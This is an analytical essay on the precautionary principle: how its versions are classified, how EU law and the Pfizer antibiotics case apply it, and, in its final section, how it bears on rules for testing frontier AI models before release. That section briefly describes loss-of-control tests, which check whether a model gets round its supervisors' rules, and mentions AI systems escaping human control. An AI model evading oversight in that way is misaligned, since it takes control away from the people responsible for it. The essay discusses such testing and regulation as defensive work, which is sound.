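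Joel Tickner's "precautionary assessment", which also belongs to this group, has six steps. Officials define the problem, identify the people involved, decide who is responsible for proving what, assess the effects on health and the environment, compare alternatives, and finally choose a measure, which they revise as they learn more. Sandin objected in 2007 that procedural requirements are so varied that a procedural principle would soon become indistinguishable from the legal, moral and rational rules around it. Tickner's steps partly support this objection, since any competent inquiry into food safety would begin by defining the problem.

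Some writers combine all the functions in one principle. Lauren Hartzell-Nichols has proposed one that applies only to catastrophic threats. Its eight conditions cover what counts as a catastrophe, how much officials need to know and which measures are suitable. Steel and the economist Alan Randall have proposed combined principles that officials can adjust to each case.

The boundaries between these categories are uncertain. The encyclopedia discusses toxicologists' safety factors under epistemic principles, but also reports an argument that they are procedural because regulators use them as assumptions and need not believe them.

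### Demanding action or barring an argument

Principles also differ in form. A prescriptive principle requires an action, whereas an argumentative one only limits the arguments people may use in making a decision. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues drew this distinction in 2002. Principle 15 is the usual example of an argumentative principle.

If a food law copied the wording of Principle 15, the agency could not justify its ban with that law alone. The law would only stop the manufacturer from using the lack of proof as an argument against the ban. The manufacturer could still argue that a lower dose would be safe enough, or that the rat studies were too poor to suggest any serious threat.

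The wording of Principle 15 is easy to misread. Hanekamp, a critic of precaution, notes in *Neither Acceptable nor Certain* that people call it the "triple-negative definition", because it amounts to "not having scientific certainty is not a justification for not regulating". Readers who cancel two of the negatives can wrongly conclude that uncertainty is a justification for regulating. That doesn't follow, just as the fact that a customer's red hair is no reason for a bank to refuse her a loan doesn't make it a reason to give her one.

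An argumentative principle can still have large effects. Steel thinks that if uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, officials need decision rules that work under uncertainty, and that this counts against traditional methods such as cost-benefit analysis. An agency required to use cost-benefit analysis could not act on the preservative until it had estimated how many cancers a ban would prevent and the value of preventing each one.

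### From non-preclusion to prohibition

Many writers simply call versions of the principle weak or strong. The legal scholar Richard Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, rejects the strong ones, under which regulators must prohibit activities or impose technology controls on them because they pose uncertain risks. He separates four versions, which Sunstein restates in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003):

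1. Non-preclusion: a lack of scientific certainty about activities that pose a risk of substantial harm should not rule out regulation.
2. Margin of safety: regulation should include a margin of safety, which limits activities to below the level at which nobody has found or predicted adverse effects.
3. Best available technology: regulators should require the best available technology for activities with an uncertain potential for substantial harm, unless supporters of the activities can show that they present no appreciable risk.
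4. Prohibition: regulators should prohibit activities with an uncertain potential for substantial harm, unless supporters of the activities can show that they present no appreciable risk.

Sunstein's text has "the absence of scientific uncertainty" in the non-preclusion version, but he clearly means certainty.

The agency's proposal is an example of prohibition. Non-preclusion would allow the agency to ban the preservative but not require it to. A margin of safety would keep the amount people eat below the highest dose that had no apparent effect. The technology version might require sausage makers to install the best equipment for reducing how much preservative they need.

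The technology and prohibition versions apply to the same activities and have the same exemption, so they differ only in the regulatory tool. Sunstein concludes that precautionary principles vary in how much uncertainty triggers them and in what regulators then do, and that every regulatory tool has a corresponding precautionary principle. He adds a disclosure version, which would require a warning label on the sausages, and an economic incentives version, which might tax the preservative.

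The four versions are therefore at best a rough guide to strictness. If the preservative works only at doses above the margin of safety, a limit would remove it from sausages, just as a ban would. New equipment might cost the makers very little.

Writers also disagree about how to classify the Rio Declaration. Sunstein includes it among the weak versions, to which he thinks no reasonable person could object. Hanekamp argues from legal experience that even Rio should be read as prohibitory. He may be right about how some officials use it, but Principle 15 does not mention prohibition or put the burden of proof on anyone. A label such as "strong" means little unless the writer specifies whether it describes a text or how governments apply it.

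Stewart thinks that uncertainty alone does not justify precaution, and that strong versions of the precautionary principle would make society worse off. He still wants regulators to consider people's aversion to risks of large harm and the value of learning more before an activity goes ahead. The agency might keep the preservative off the market for these reasons until someone ran a better study. Its argument would be close to the economists' case for waiting and would not need a rule that uncertainty calls for a ban.

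### Three views of scientific uncertainty

People who want different versions of the precautionary principle often disagree about why scientists are uncertain. Luján and Todt (2011), in *Precaution*, describe three interpretations of the principle, drawn from academic writing, policy documents and controversies over chemicals and genetically modified organisms.

In the risk-based interpretation, uncertainty is a temporary lack of data. Regulators need some scientific basis, however incomplete, for suspecting harm. They assess the risk in the usual way, and precaution affects only what they do about it. Luján and Todt put the European Commission in this group. A food agency that took this view would restrict the preservative and expect larger studies to settle the question.

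In the epistemological limits interpretation, all scientific knowledge is uncertain because results depend on scientists' choices, such as which model to use or how to extrapolate from rats to people. Precaution therefore has to change how scientists assess risks. They might give more weight to avoiding missed dangers, use quick tests, or combine several kinds of evidence that are each inconclusive alone. For example, an agency could base its decision about a chemical on rat studies, cell studies and data on similar chemicals taken together.

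In the technology selection interpretation, uncertainty comes from technologies that are inherently capable of harm and that people cannot fully control. Regulators do not need to calculate the risk in detail. They favour technologies that are, for example, flexible and reversible, and look for substitutes for the rest. The agency would ask whether better refrigeration could replace the preservative.

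These views led to different positions in the debate over REACH, the European Union's law on chemicals. The Commission saw the law mainly as a way to collect information on each chemical's toxicity to help regulators control its use. Critics who stress the limits of science replied that studying chemicals one at a time does little to reduce the overall uncertainty about some 30,000 substances. They proposed studying groups of similar chemicals, even if the results were less accurate for each one. Supporters of technology selection thought that toxicity studies took too much time and money and rarely gave definite answers, so they preferred to look for safer alternatives.

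Luján and Todt claim that people's views of uncertainty and precaution consistently go together, but not that the former cause the latter. The interpretations are sometimes compatible. Tickner, for example, thinks regulators can use technology selection in some cases and revised methods of assessment in others.

### The measures themselves

Measures can also be classified by instrument. Trouwborst lists the ones typically associated with the precautionary principle: research, environmental impact assessment, safety margins, a burden of proof on those proposing an activity, and moratoriums, which he considers the most obviously precautionary. Any other measure can qualify if it is effective and proportional. He is writing about environmental law, but a food agency could use similar instruments. Its proposed ban combines two, since it is a moratorium that the manufacturer can end by meeting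 a burden of proof.

Several of these instruments also appear in the other schemes. A safety margin can be a number in a regulation, one of Stewart's four versions, or an assumption that toxicologists make about human sensitivity. The encyclopedia treats the burden of proof as a procedural principle, Stewart makes it part of the technology and prohibition versions, and Luján and Todt see it as a way of allowing for the limits of science. Two writers can therefore both support "a margin of safety" while one wants a stricter limit and the other wants a different way of estimating the danger.

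### The proposed ban under every scheme

The last column of the table shows what would happen to each label if researchers later proved that the preservative causes cancer in people and the agency kept its ban.

| Scheme | Question it answers | Label for the proposed ban | After proof of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | What is the principle for? | Action-guiding, epistemic or procedural, depending on the agency's reasoning | An epistemic assumption gives way to a finding; the other labels can stay |
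| Form | Does the principle demand action or bar an argument? | Prescriptive | Still prescriptive; an argumentative principle would have nothing left to bar |
| Strength | What does uncertainty allow or require regulators to do? | Prohibition | The version no longer fits, because it covers an "uncertain potential" for harm |
| View of science | Where does uncertainty come from? | Risk-based, if the agency expects more data to settle the matter | The temporary gap in the data has closed |
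| Instrument | What does the government do? | Moratorium with a shifted burden of proof | Still a ban, though probably a permanent one |

The schemes are most consistent with one another for Principle 15 as Sunstein and the encyclopedia read it. On that reading, the principle is procedural in function, argumentative in form and close to non-preclusion in strength.

The classifications are hardest to reconcile for texts that mix several ideas, such as the final declaration of the first European Seas at Risk conference, which Hanekamp quotes. The declaration first rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, which is an argumentative principle. It then puts the burden of proof on those responsible for an activity, which is procedural. It also makes even a small doubt about safety sufficient to stop an activity if the worst case is serious enough, which is a very strong action-guiding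 rule. Finally, it calls for avoiding potentially harmful activities if less harmful alternatives exist, which is technology selection. Someone could accept the first demand and reject the rest, so it makes little sense to be for or against "the principle" in this declaration.

The agency's proposed ban rests on a suspicion. Proof of harm would turn it from precaution into prevention in the legal sense, but its classification by instrument would hardly change. The Delaney Clause, an American rule against carcinogens in food additives, is also a ban. As Sunstein summarizes the Food and Drug Administration's interpretation, it banned carcinogens that posed a risk to people of more than one in a million. Applying it this way requires officials to identify a carcinogen and estimate how dangerous it is. If their evidence establishes the cause, the ban is prevention on de Sadeleer's test, even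 though the risk is tiny.

A principle's strength is a better guide to whether it is meant for uncertain harm, but only for the technology and prohibition versions, which apply when the potential for harm is uncertain. The margin of safety version suits a known poison just as well. A principle's form also helps, because a government needs an argumentative principle only while opponents can still object that the harm is unproven.

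The classification by views of science is most useful for explaining why writers disagree about the boundary between precaution and prevention. If uncertainty is a temporary gap in the data, precaution becomes prevention when researchers fill the gap, much as de Sadeleer's distinction suggests. If all scientific knowledge is uncertain, the change is a matter of degree, which is closer to Trouwborst's view. The distinction hardly matters to someone who would reject the preservative because refrigeration is safer, since that reason doesn't depend on proof of harm.

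None of the five schemes tests for the intention that Sandin's definition requires, so a ban meant only to help a rival manufacturer could still count as a moratorium with a shifted burden of proof.

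## What each ground justifies: how strict a rule, who must prove what, and for how long

A food agency that bans a preservative on suspicion of harm needs less evidence than one that bans it on proof, but it takes on other duties, such as looking for better evidence and reviewing the ban. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out these duties for the European Union (EU). In 2002, the EU's Court of First Instance, now the General Court, applied them in a case about antibiotics in animal feed.

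For many years, farmers had added very low doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals gain weight faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. As Olivier Segnana recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), the Danish Veterinary Laboratory warned that bacteria in animals could become resistant to virginiamycin and related drugs. If the resistance reached people, doctors might no longer be able to use those drugs against human infections. Denmark banned virginiamycin, but the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition thought the Danish data did not justify a ban. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, nevertheless withdrew permission for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics throughout the EU. Pfizer challenged the decision in court and lost.

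### The evidence that triggers a rule

The Commission's threshold for precaution is "reasonable grounds for concern". Somebody must have identified a possible harmful effect, and scientists must have evaluated the risk as fully as they can and still be unable to determine it with enough certainty. The Commission expects scientists to attempt four steps before officials act: identify the hazard, relate the dose to the effect, estimate how many people or animals are exposed, and combine the results into an overall estimate.

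Officials do not need to prove cause and effect, measure the relationship between dose and response, or quantify the probability of harm. They should also consider the views of a minority of scientists if that minority is credible and reputable. In the dispute over hormones in beef, the WTO's appeal body likewise held that a risk assessment does not have to be quantitative or establish a minimum degree of risk.

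The threshold is partly political because the concern must be that the effects may be inconsistent with the level of protection a society has chosen. Two governments with the same studies can therefore properly reach different decisions. Trouwborst's version for international environmental law instead sets a fixed minimum of serious or irreversible harm.

In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), Pfizer argued that the EU had to show that harm was probable. The Court of First Instance rejected this but agreed with the company that officials may not base a preventive measure on a purely hypothetical view of the risk, meaning suppositions that scientists have not yet verified. The available data must document the risk adequately, even if they do not fully prove it. The judges pointed out that nobody can show scientifically that antibiotics in feed carry no risk, now or in future. If conjecture were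 enough, officials could therefore ban any additive.

"Purely hypothetical" refers to the state of the evidence, so it does not exclude future harms. Danish doctors were not yet treating people with drugs of virginiamycin's class, so Denmark faced no acute threat, but the court still allowed the EU to preserve the drugs for later use. It relied on three scientific studies for the possible link between antibiotics in animal feed and antibiotic resistance in humans. An official who had only remarked that new uses of antibiotics always seem to end badly would not have met the standard.

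The court also let the Council depart from the opinion of its own scientific committee, which had said that a full assessment would need quantitative evidence of how much resistance passes from livestock. An institution that rejects such an opinion must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. The court thought that scientists should assess the risk and that politicians, who answer to the public, should decide whether it is acceptable.

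Prevention has a higher threshold because officials need an established cause. The Council could not have used it in 1998. According to the court's press release, which Times Higher Education printed in *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), nobody had proved a link between these additives and resistance in people.

### How strict the rule may be

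Once officials have grounds to act, proportionality limits how far they may go. As Trouwborst reads international environmental law, the measure should match the likelihood and gravity of the harm. The Commission instead says that measures must not be disproportionate to the *level of protection* a society has chosen.

The two formulas can give different answers. If a country has chosen an extremely high level of protection for drinking water, banning a chemical with a tiny chance of causing mild illness may be proportionate to that choice but excessive for the risk. The court reduced the difference by listing factors officials may consider when deciding which risks are unacceptable, including how severe and widespread the harm would be, whether it would last or could be reversed, and how concrete the danger looks in light of current science. Officials who use these factors will usually choose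 a level of protection that reflects the size of the risk. The court also held that the EU's duty to ensure a high level of health protection does not require the highest level technically possible.

The Commission rules out aiming for zero risk and tells officials to look for less restrictive measures that protect people equally well, such as tighter controls, reduced exposure or provisional limits. Officials should compare the drawbacks of acting with those of doing nothing, in the short and long term, and the measure must bring an overall advantage. The comparison need not be purely financial, and protecting public health should carry more weight than economic considerations. Precaution may lead officials to fund research or warn the public instead of passing a binding rule, and sometimes the right decision is to do nothing.

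These limits apply to prevention too, since the Commission says they cover all measures for managing risk. So proof that a substance causes cancer does not by itself justify a ban. If toxicologists know how many cancers each dose causes, officials can often set a limit that meets the chosen level of protection and leaves the substance on sale.

The Commission also links precaution to prevention by requiring consistency. A precautionary measure should be similar in nature and scope to measures already taken in equivalent areas where the data are complete. Banning a suspected carcinogen completely while allowing low doses of an equally potent proven one would be odd. But officials cannot set a safe dose if nobody knows what dose is safe, and the Commission accepts that a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response. Precaution can then justify a stricter measure than prevention would,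 despite weaker evidence. This is easier to accept if the measure is temporary.

The court found that the virginiamycin ban was not disproportionate to the aim of protecting human health. Resistance is virtually irreversible once it has spread, which helped the Council's case. The Council had also banned only the antibiotics that both doctors and farmers used, and left four others on the market.

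### What shifting the burden of proof demands

The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. When studies of an additive conflict, it stays on sale if the regulator has to prove harm, but stays off the market if the manufacturer has to prove safety.

A manufacturer with the burden of proof has to prove safety only to some threshold, just as a regulator with the burden would have to prove harm to some threshold. Critics of precaution often assume that the manufacturer must prove safety with absolute certainty, which nobody can do. Pfizer called such a demand a *probatio diabolica*, a devil's proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the critics' assumption as a common misconception. The standard of proof therefore matters as well as who has to meet it.

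A legislator who shifts the burden of proof without stating a standard might be asking for a modest study or for something impossible. If 3,000 people take an additive and none of them falls ill, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that it harms fewer than about one person in 1,000. They would need about 3 million people to show in the same way that it harms fewer than one in a million, and no trial could show that the risk is zero.

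European law already puts the burden of proof on companies for products such as drugs, pesticides and food additives, which they may sell only after approval. The Commission calls this a way of applying the precautionary principle. Until companies have done the scientific work needed to evaluate the risk, officials may not authorise the substance, "unless exceptionally for test purposes". Without that exception, companies could not run trials to produce the evidence.

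For products that need no prior approval, the Commission would let officials shift the burden of proof case by case, but not as a general rule. Virginiamycin already had approval, so Pfizer argued that the authorities had to prove the danger. The Council replied that a producer must remain able to show that its product meets the conditions for approval. As Segnana summarizes the judgment, the EU institutions had to show that their scientific assessment was as thorough as possible and gave sufficient indications of a risk, but they did not have to prove that the risk was real or serious. This burden was lighter than the one prevention would have given them.

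The burden of proof also affects how much people learn. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that companies have an incentive to study a product if they must show it is safe, whereas under a rule of "safe until proven otherwise" they may deliberately avoid finding out. She proposes sharing the burden, with opponents of an activity providing some evidence that it might cause serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents providing certain information to get it approved. This seems the best arrangement for precaution, because each side supplies what it can most easily obtain and neither can win by staying silent.

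### When a rule should end

A precautionary rule rests on incomplete knowledge, so the Commission wants officials to continue research and re-examine the rule as results arrive. The rule should last as long as the data remain inadequate and the risk still seems too high to impose on society, so its duration depends more on scientific progress than on a set date.

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health has a similar provision. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, a member may adopt a provisional measure based on the relevant information it has. To keep the measure, it must seek the information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time. The WTO's appeal body has held that a measure must meet all four requirements, so a government that stops looking for evidence violates the provision even if its original suspicion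 was sound. The Commission adds that governments should not be able to excuse excessive delays by citing tight budgets or other political priorities.

The Council described its antibiotics ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigations. Their results could affect the ban in three ways:

- If good studies showed that resistance rarely passes from animals to people, the Council should lift or relax the ban. It could not insist on proof that no risk remained. Cuatrecasas' *Case Law*, a law firm's summary of European rulings on pesticides, states that authorities may not make relaxing a measure conditional on such proof.
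- If studies proved the link, the ban could continue as prevention.
- If the results were inconclusive, the Council could keep the ban while it still judged the risk too high, provided that somebody was looking for an answer.

Under the last of these, a temporary ban could continue for decades. A fixed expiry date would prevent that, but it could end the protection just before an important study was due. A better safeguard is a fixed date by which officials must publish what they have learned and give fresh reasons for keeping the rule. This would also show whether anyone is collecting the better information they say they are waiting for, since waiting has little value otherwise.

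Preventive rules need less continuing research and review than precautionary ones. A limit on asbestos dust remains justified without a research programme because researchers established long ago that the dust causes disease. The limit would no longer be justified if nobody were exposed any longer, if the finding proved wrong, or if a less restrictive safeguard worked equally well. Officials should still check for such changes, but they need not treat the rule as provisional.

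### Randall's scheme

The Commission's limits do not specify how the strength of the evidence, the size of the threat and the strictness of the measure should depend on one another. Randall addressed this in 2011 with a general form, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that uses thresholds for evidence (*E*), threat (*T*) and remedy (*R*). If a threat is graver than *T* and the evidence for it exceeds *E*, officials should choose a remedy stronger than *R*.

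In this scheme, a threat is a chance of harm, so its seriousness depends on how large the harm would be and how likely it is. Evidence reflects how incomplete people's knowledge is. Remedies range from averting the threat to repairing the damage and adapting to whatever remains. They should also produce more evidence about the threat and about which remedies work. The more likely a remedy is to do this, the less evidence Randall requires before officials use it, and the less serious the threat has to be.

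Denmark's ban on virginiamycin could have protected people while also producing evidence. If Danish farmers stopped using the drug while farmers in neighbouring countries continued, researchers could compare resistance rates between the countries. A Europe-wide ban protects more people, but researchers can then only compare rates before and after it. On Randall's approach, the wider ban would therefore need stronger evidence, all else being equal.

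Randall's own principle partly specifies *E*, *T* and *R*. It applies when there is credible scientific evidence of a plausible threat of disproportionate harm, and it calls for measures beyond what ordinary risk management recommends. He uses "ordinary risk management" to mean assessing the risk scientifically and then choosing a policy, often through cost-benefit analysis. He does not claim that the principle can settle a decision alone, because officials must weigh it against other moral, political, economic and legal considerations. It is more useful for checking whether a measure fits the evidence than for choosing the measure.

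### Steel's scheme

Steel gives officials more detailed instructions. His principle has three parts:

- **Meta precautionary principle:** uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats.
- **Precautionary tripod:** if a threat meets a stated harm condition, and people's knowledge of it meets a stated knowledge condition, officials should take a recommended precaution.
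- **Proportionality:** officials must adjust the parts of the tripod to one another. This involves consistency, meaning that the same version of the principle must not also recommend against the precaution, and efficiency, meaning that officials should choose the least costly of the precautions that the version can consistently recommend.

To get a usable version, officials first choose a safety target and define the harm as missing it. They then choose the least demanding knowledge condition that gives a consistent result.

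Virginiamycin can illustrate the procedure. Suppose the target is to keep virginiamycin's class of drugs effective in human medicine, so the harm is the spread of resistance to those drugs. The proposed precaution is to ban virginiamycin in feed. The ban could conceivably cause the same harm, because low doses of antibiotics are said to prevent some animal diseases. If more animals fell ill without them, vets might prescribe larger doses of similar antibiotics, which might spread resistance. Suppose also that nobody has yet found evidence of this.

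| Knowledge condition | Does using virginiamycin in feed meet it? | Does banning it in feed meet it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can rule out that it spreads resistance | Yes | Yes | Inconsistent, because the version recommends the ban and also recommends against it |
| Credible studies indicate that it may spread resistance | Yes | No | Consistent, and the version recommends the ban |
| Scientists have proved that it spreads resistance in people | No | No | No action until there is proof |

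Steel's procedure selects the condition about credible studies because it is the least demanding one that works. Waiting for proof would also conflict with the meta principle if it led to continual delay. The condition is close to the court's rule, which excludes mere conjecture without requiring proof, but Steel's reason is different. He excludes conjecture because it counts equally against the remedy.

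Efficiency then determines which precaution to take. Monitoring hospitals for resistant infections would cost less than a ban, but it would miss the target because it would detect resistance only after it had begun to spread, when it might be too late to reverse. Banning all eight antibiotics would cost more than banning the four that doctors also use, and would give no extra protection if the other four did not make bacteria resistant to human medicines. Among these options, applying Steel's scheme leads to roughly what the Council did.

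The answer could change if studies later indicated that vets were prescribing more antibiotics and spreading resistance. The ban would then also meet the knowledge condition, and the version would become inconsistent. Officials might respond by combining the ban with limits on veterinary prescriptions. The scheme is less helpful for deciding whether the target is worth its cost, because officials can use efficiency to find the cheapest way of meeting a target but not to decide whether to choose an easier one.

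### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein and other critics argue that the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. A pesticide may poison rivers if a government allows it, but if the government bans it, pests may destroy the harvest and people may go hungry. Waiting a year for more research leaves one of these dangers in place. A rule against doing anything that might cause serious harm would therefore exclude all three choices and give the government no guidance.

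Sandin replies that the contradiction arises only if nobody has specified which outcome to guard against. Banning the pesticide is a precaution against poisoned rivers but not against hunger, so a government that decides to take precautions against poisoned rivers knows to ban it.

This reply is sound, but it does not cover cases where the remedy may threaten the outcome that officials have named, as the feed ban might if sick animals received more antibiotics. Steel's requirement of consistency disqualifies any version of the principle that forbids its own remedy. Officials must then ask for better evidence, define the harm more narrowly or find another precaution. Asking for better evidence will not help if the evidence that the remedy would cause the harm is as good as the evidence against the activity, so in that case officials will have to take one of the other two options.

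The objection therefore succeeds against the slogan "better safe than sorry" and against any principle that prohibits all possible serious harms at once. It fails against versions that name an outcome and include a suitable knowledge condition, and against a purely argumentative principle, which forbids no option. But somebody still has to decide which outcome to name, and neither Sandin's maxim nor Steel's consistency test determines that choice.

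### When one precaution causes another harm

According to the risk trade-off objection, precaution can recommend something, but following the recommendation may do more harm than good. This can happen even when a ban is a good precaution against the outcome it is meant to prevent.

Suppose officials think there is one chance in ten that a pesticide is contaminating wells, in which case it will kill 300 people over the next decade. Without the pesticide, there is one chance in four of a crop failure that would kill 80 people. On average, allowing the pesticide would lead to 30 deaths and banning it would lead to 20, so the ban is better. If agronomists then find that a crop failure would kill 200 people, the ban is still a precaution against poisoned wells and not against hunger, but it would now lead to 50 deaths on average, and the government should look for another solution.

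Naming the outcome therefore answers the charge of contradiction but does not answer most of the trade-off objection. It does make the trade-off easier to see. If a minister says that the ban is meant to protect wells, it is obvious that she has not yet considered the harvest. She then has to compare the consequences of acting and of not acting, as the European Commission requires.

The risk of crop failure should have to meet the same standard of evidence as the risk of contamination. A manufacturer's mere suggestion that some unknown pest might appear is as hypothetical as the conjectures that the court ruled out in *Pfizer*. But if agronomists have seen a pest destroy unsprayed fields nearby, officials have reasonable grounds for concern about crop failure as well as contamination.

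The objection about competing risks applies to prevention as well. Proof that the pesticide kills people would raise the estimate of its harm, but farmers would still need some way to protect their crops. Competing risks are a reason to design any rule carefully, whatever its ground. They count against precaution in particular only when its defenders ignore them.

### What pessimism needs before it supports a rule

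A pessimistic official might oppose virginiamycin because she expects any routine use of drugs on farms to end badly. To justify a rule on that ground, she needs evidence for her forecast and evidence that the rule would improve the outcome.

Past cases could provide evidence for the forecast. If 3 of the last 60 feed additives turned out to be harmful after approval, a regulator can reasonably estimate that about one in twenty new additives will be harmful too. That is a good reason to test all of them before sale, because a test costs little compared with the harm it may prevent, but a weak reason to ban the next additive, which is probably harmless.

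Evidence about a whole class of products can sometimes support a ban on one of them if it is specific enough. The Council banned a second antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, without asking its scientific committee for an opinion on it. According to the press release printed by Times Higher Education, the court accepted this because research had identified the risk of transfer as highest for certain classes of antibiotics, and the institutions had found that bacitracin zinc belonged to one of them. A general distrust of farmers or drug companies would not have been enough.

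Evidence that the rule works is a separate matter, and, as with the dying lake, the more pessimistic person may have less reason to act. Suppose one official puts the chance that a drug will become useless at 90 per cent, mainly because hospitals overuse it, and thinks that banning it in animal feed would reduce this to 88 per cent. Her more optimistic colleague puts the chance at 20 per cent but thinks that feed is the main cause and that a ban would reduce the chance to 5 per cent. The ban would reduce the danger by 2 percentage points on the first official's figures and by 15 on her colleague's.

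The Commission allows scientists to use a worst-case hypothesis when data are inadequate, but warns that combining several will exaggerate the real risk. An official who relies on a worst-case hypothesis should therefore disclose it, so that others can see how much of her forecast comes from data. She should also say what evidence would prove the forecast wrong, and by what date, because a prediction that things will eventually go badly can never be proved wrong and so never gives anyone a reason to lift the rule.

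The official can argue from precaution if she names an outcome and has evidence that it may happen and that the rule would help. If the cause is established, she can argue from prevention. The limits on that ground then apply to her rule, however pessimistic she was at the start.

### The three grounds compared

| | Precaution | Prevention (legal sense) | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that triggers a rule | Reasonable grounds for concern about a named outcome; conjecture is not enough, but proof is unnecessary | An established cause of harm | None by itself; it needs evidence for the forecast and evidence that the rule works |
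| How strict the rule may be | Proportionate to the likelihood and gravity of the harm; a ban may be justified if the missing data rule out milder measures | Proportionate to the likelihood and gravity of the harm; known doses and effects often allow a more exact limit | No stricter than the added evidence justifies |
| Who must prove what | Officials show sufficient signs of a risk; a law may require producers to show safety to a stated standard, but not zero risk | Officials show the cause, unless a law already requires producers to show safety | Whoever makes the forecast supports it and shows that the rule would help |
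| What would end the rule | Evidence that the risk is acceptable; officials must keep reviewing the rule, and proof of harm turns it into prevention | The cause or the exposure disappears, the finding proves wrong, or a milder safeguard works as well | Failure of the forecast or of the rule, which officials can recognise only if they have said in advance what would count as failure |

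## Rules that require AI models to be tested before release

European law requires companies to study a new drug, pesticide or food additive before they can sell it. Governments and companies are now working out similar rules for advanced AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. People in the industry call the most capable models frontier models.

A testing requirement bars a developer from releasing a model, or using it in a certain way, until someone has tested it. The developer remains free to test the model, much as European law allows trials of substances that are not yet authorised. Pauses and limits on the testing itself are a different kind of rule.

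### How pre-deployment testing works

Pre-deployment testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before users have access to it. Developers do most of it themselves, and some also bring in outside specialists or government institutes. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major American laboratories already test their models before release. The practice is less visible in China. According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of them.

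How a model is tested depends on the danger. To measure a model's skill at cyberattacks, testers can give it a copy of a company's network and see how far it breaks in. For biological weapons, they can compare how well beginners do laboratory work with and without the model's help. For loss of control, they can set a task that the model can finish only by getting round its supervisors' rules, and see whether it does.

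Test results also depend on the safeguards around the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block suspicious requests and shut out users who make them. It gives up most of that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, because anyone can then run and alter a copy. A fair test of such an "open-weight" model therefore has to leave out the company's filters.

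After a bad test result, a developer can add safeguards and test again, remove the dangerous ability, limit access to trusted customers, or withhold the model. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lets a company proceed with development or release only if it judges the risk acceptable, and requires independent verification for high-stakes decisions.

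A model can pass a safety test and still comply with many dangerous requests after release. If it refuses a dangerous request in all of 1,000 attempts, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would comply fewer than about 3 times in 1,000. If users made a million such requests a year, the model could comply with up to about 3,000 of them.

### The rules and proposals in December 2026

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce possible systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article does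 not set a pass mark or require a licence, but the Commission has separate powers to have a model restricted or withdrawn.

The Act defines systemic risk to include both actual and reasonably foreseeable harmful effects. Prevention can therefore justify Article 55 where a model has already caused harm, and precaution can justify it where there are only good reasons to expect harm.

The United States has no comparable federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation has largely stalled but could move when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Anthropic has campaigned for a testing law since June, when it argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that making companies disclose their safety practices was no longer enough. Anthropic's framework would cover models above the same 10²⁵ threshold from companies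 that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026).

In October, Anthropic turned the framework into a draft bill. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely. The government could block a release if it determined that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system that had escaped human control.

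The bill's duty to test is precautionary, because it applies to every model above a certain size, whether or not anyone suspects it of being dangerous. The power to block is closer to prevention. The bill does not require an established cause, but an official who finds an "imminent" risk must believe that the harm is close and fairly likely. In Sandin's sense, a measure against a highly probable harm is not a precaution. The word "imminent" could also make the power hard to use, because even if tests show that a model could help someone design a virus, the harm may still be years away.

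Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail:

1. Frontier companies would assess risks whenever they began to train a new model or use it internally, as well as when they released it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
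3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, in an arrangement modelled on bank supervision.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators would block the training or release of models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposes no figures for these levels.

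These principles extend the idea of required testing from release to internal use, where a model can do harm before any customer has seen it. They are mostly precautionary because they would apply before anyone had shown that a given model was dangerous.

The Chinese company DeepSeek, known for publishing its models' weights, set conditions for doing so on 3 December. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek ranks a model separately in each area and tests it without the safeguards of its online service. DeepSeek can publish a model weaker than the best open-weight model after routine checks. A model that equals or beats the best open-weight model but is behind the frontier needs further analysis and approval.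 If a model has reached the frontier, DeepSeek may not publish its weights without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin. Inc. Russia adds that without such evidence the company could delay the release, substitute another version or limit some abilities, and could still offer the model online.

This wording is precautionary and puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Stewart's prohibition version of the precautionary principle does. But DeepSeek would judge its own evidence. The policy's status is also unclear, since the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the document had disappeared from the company's website by 4 December.

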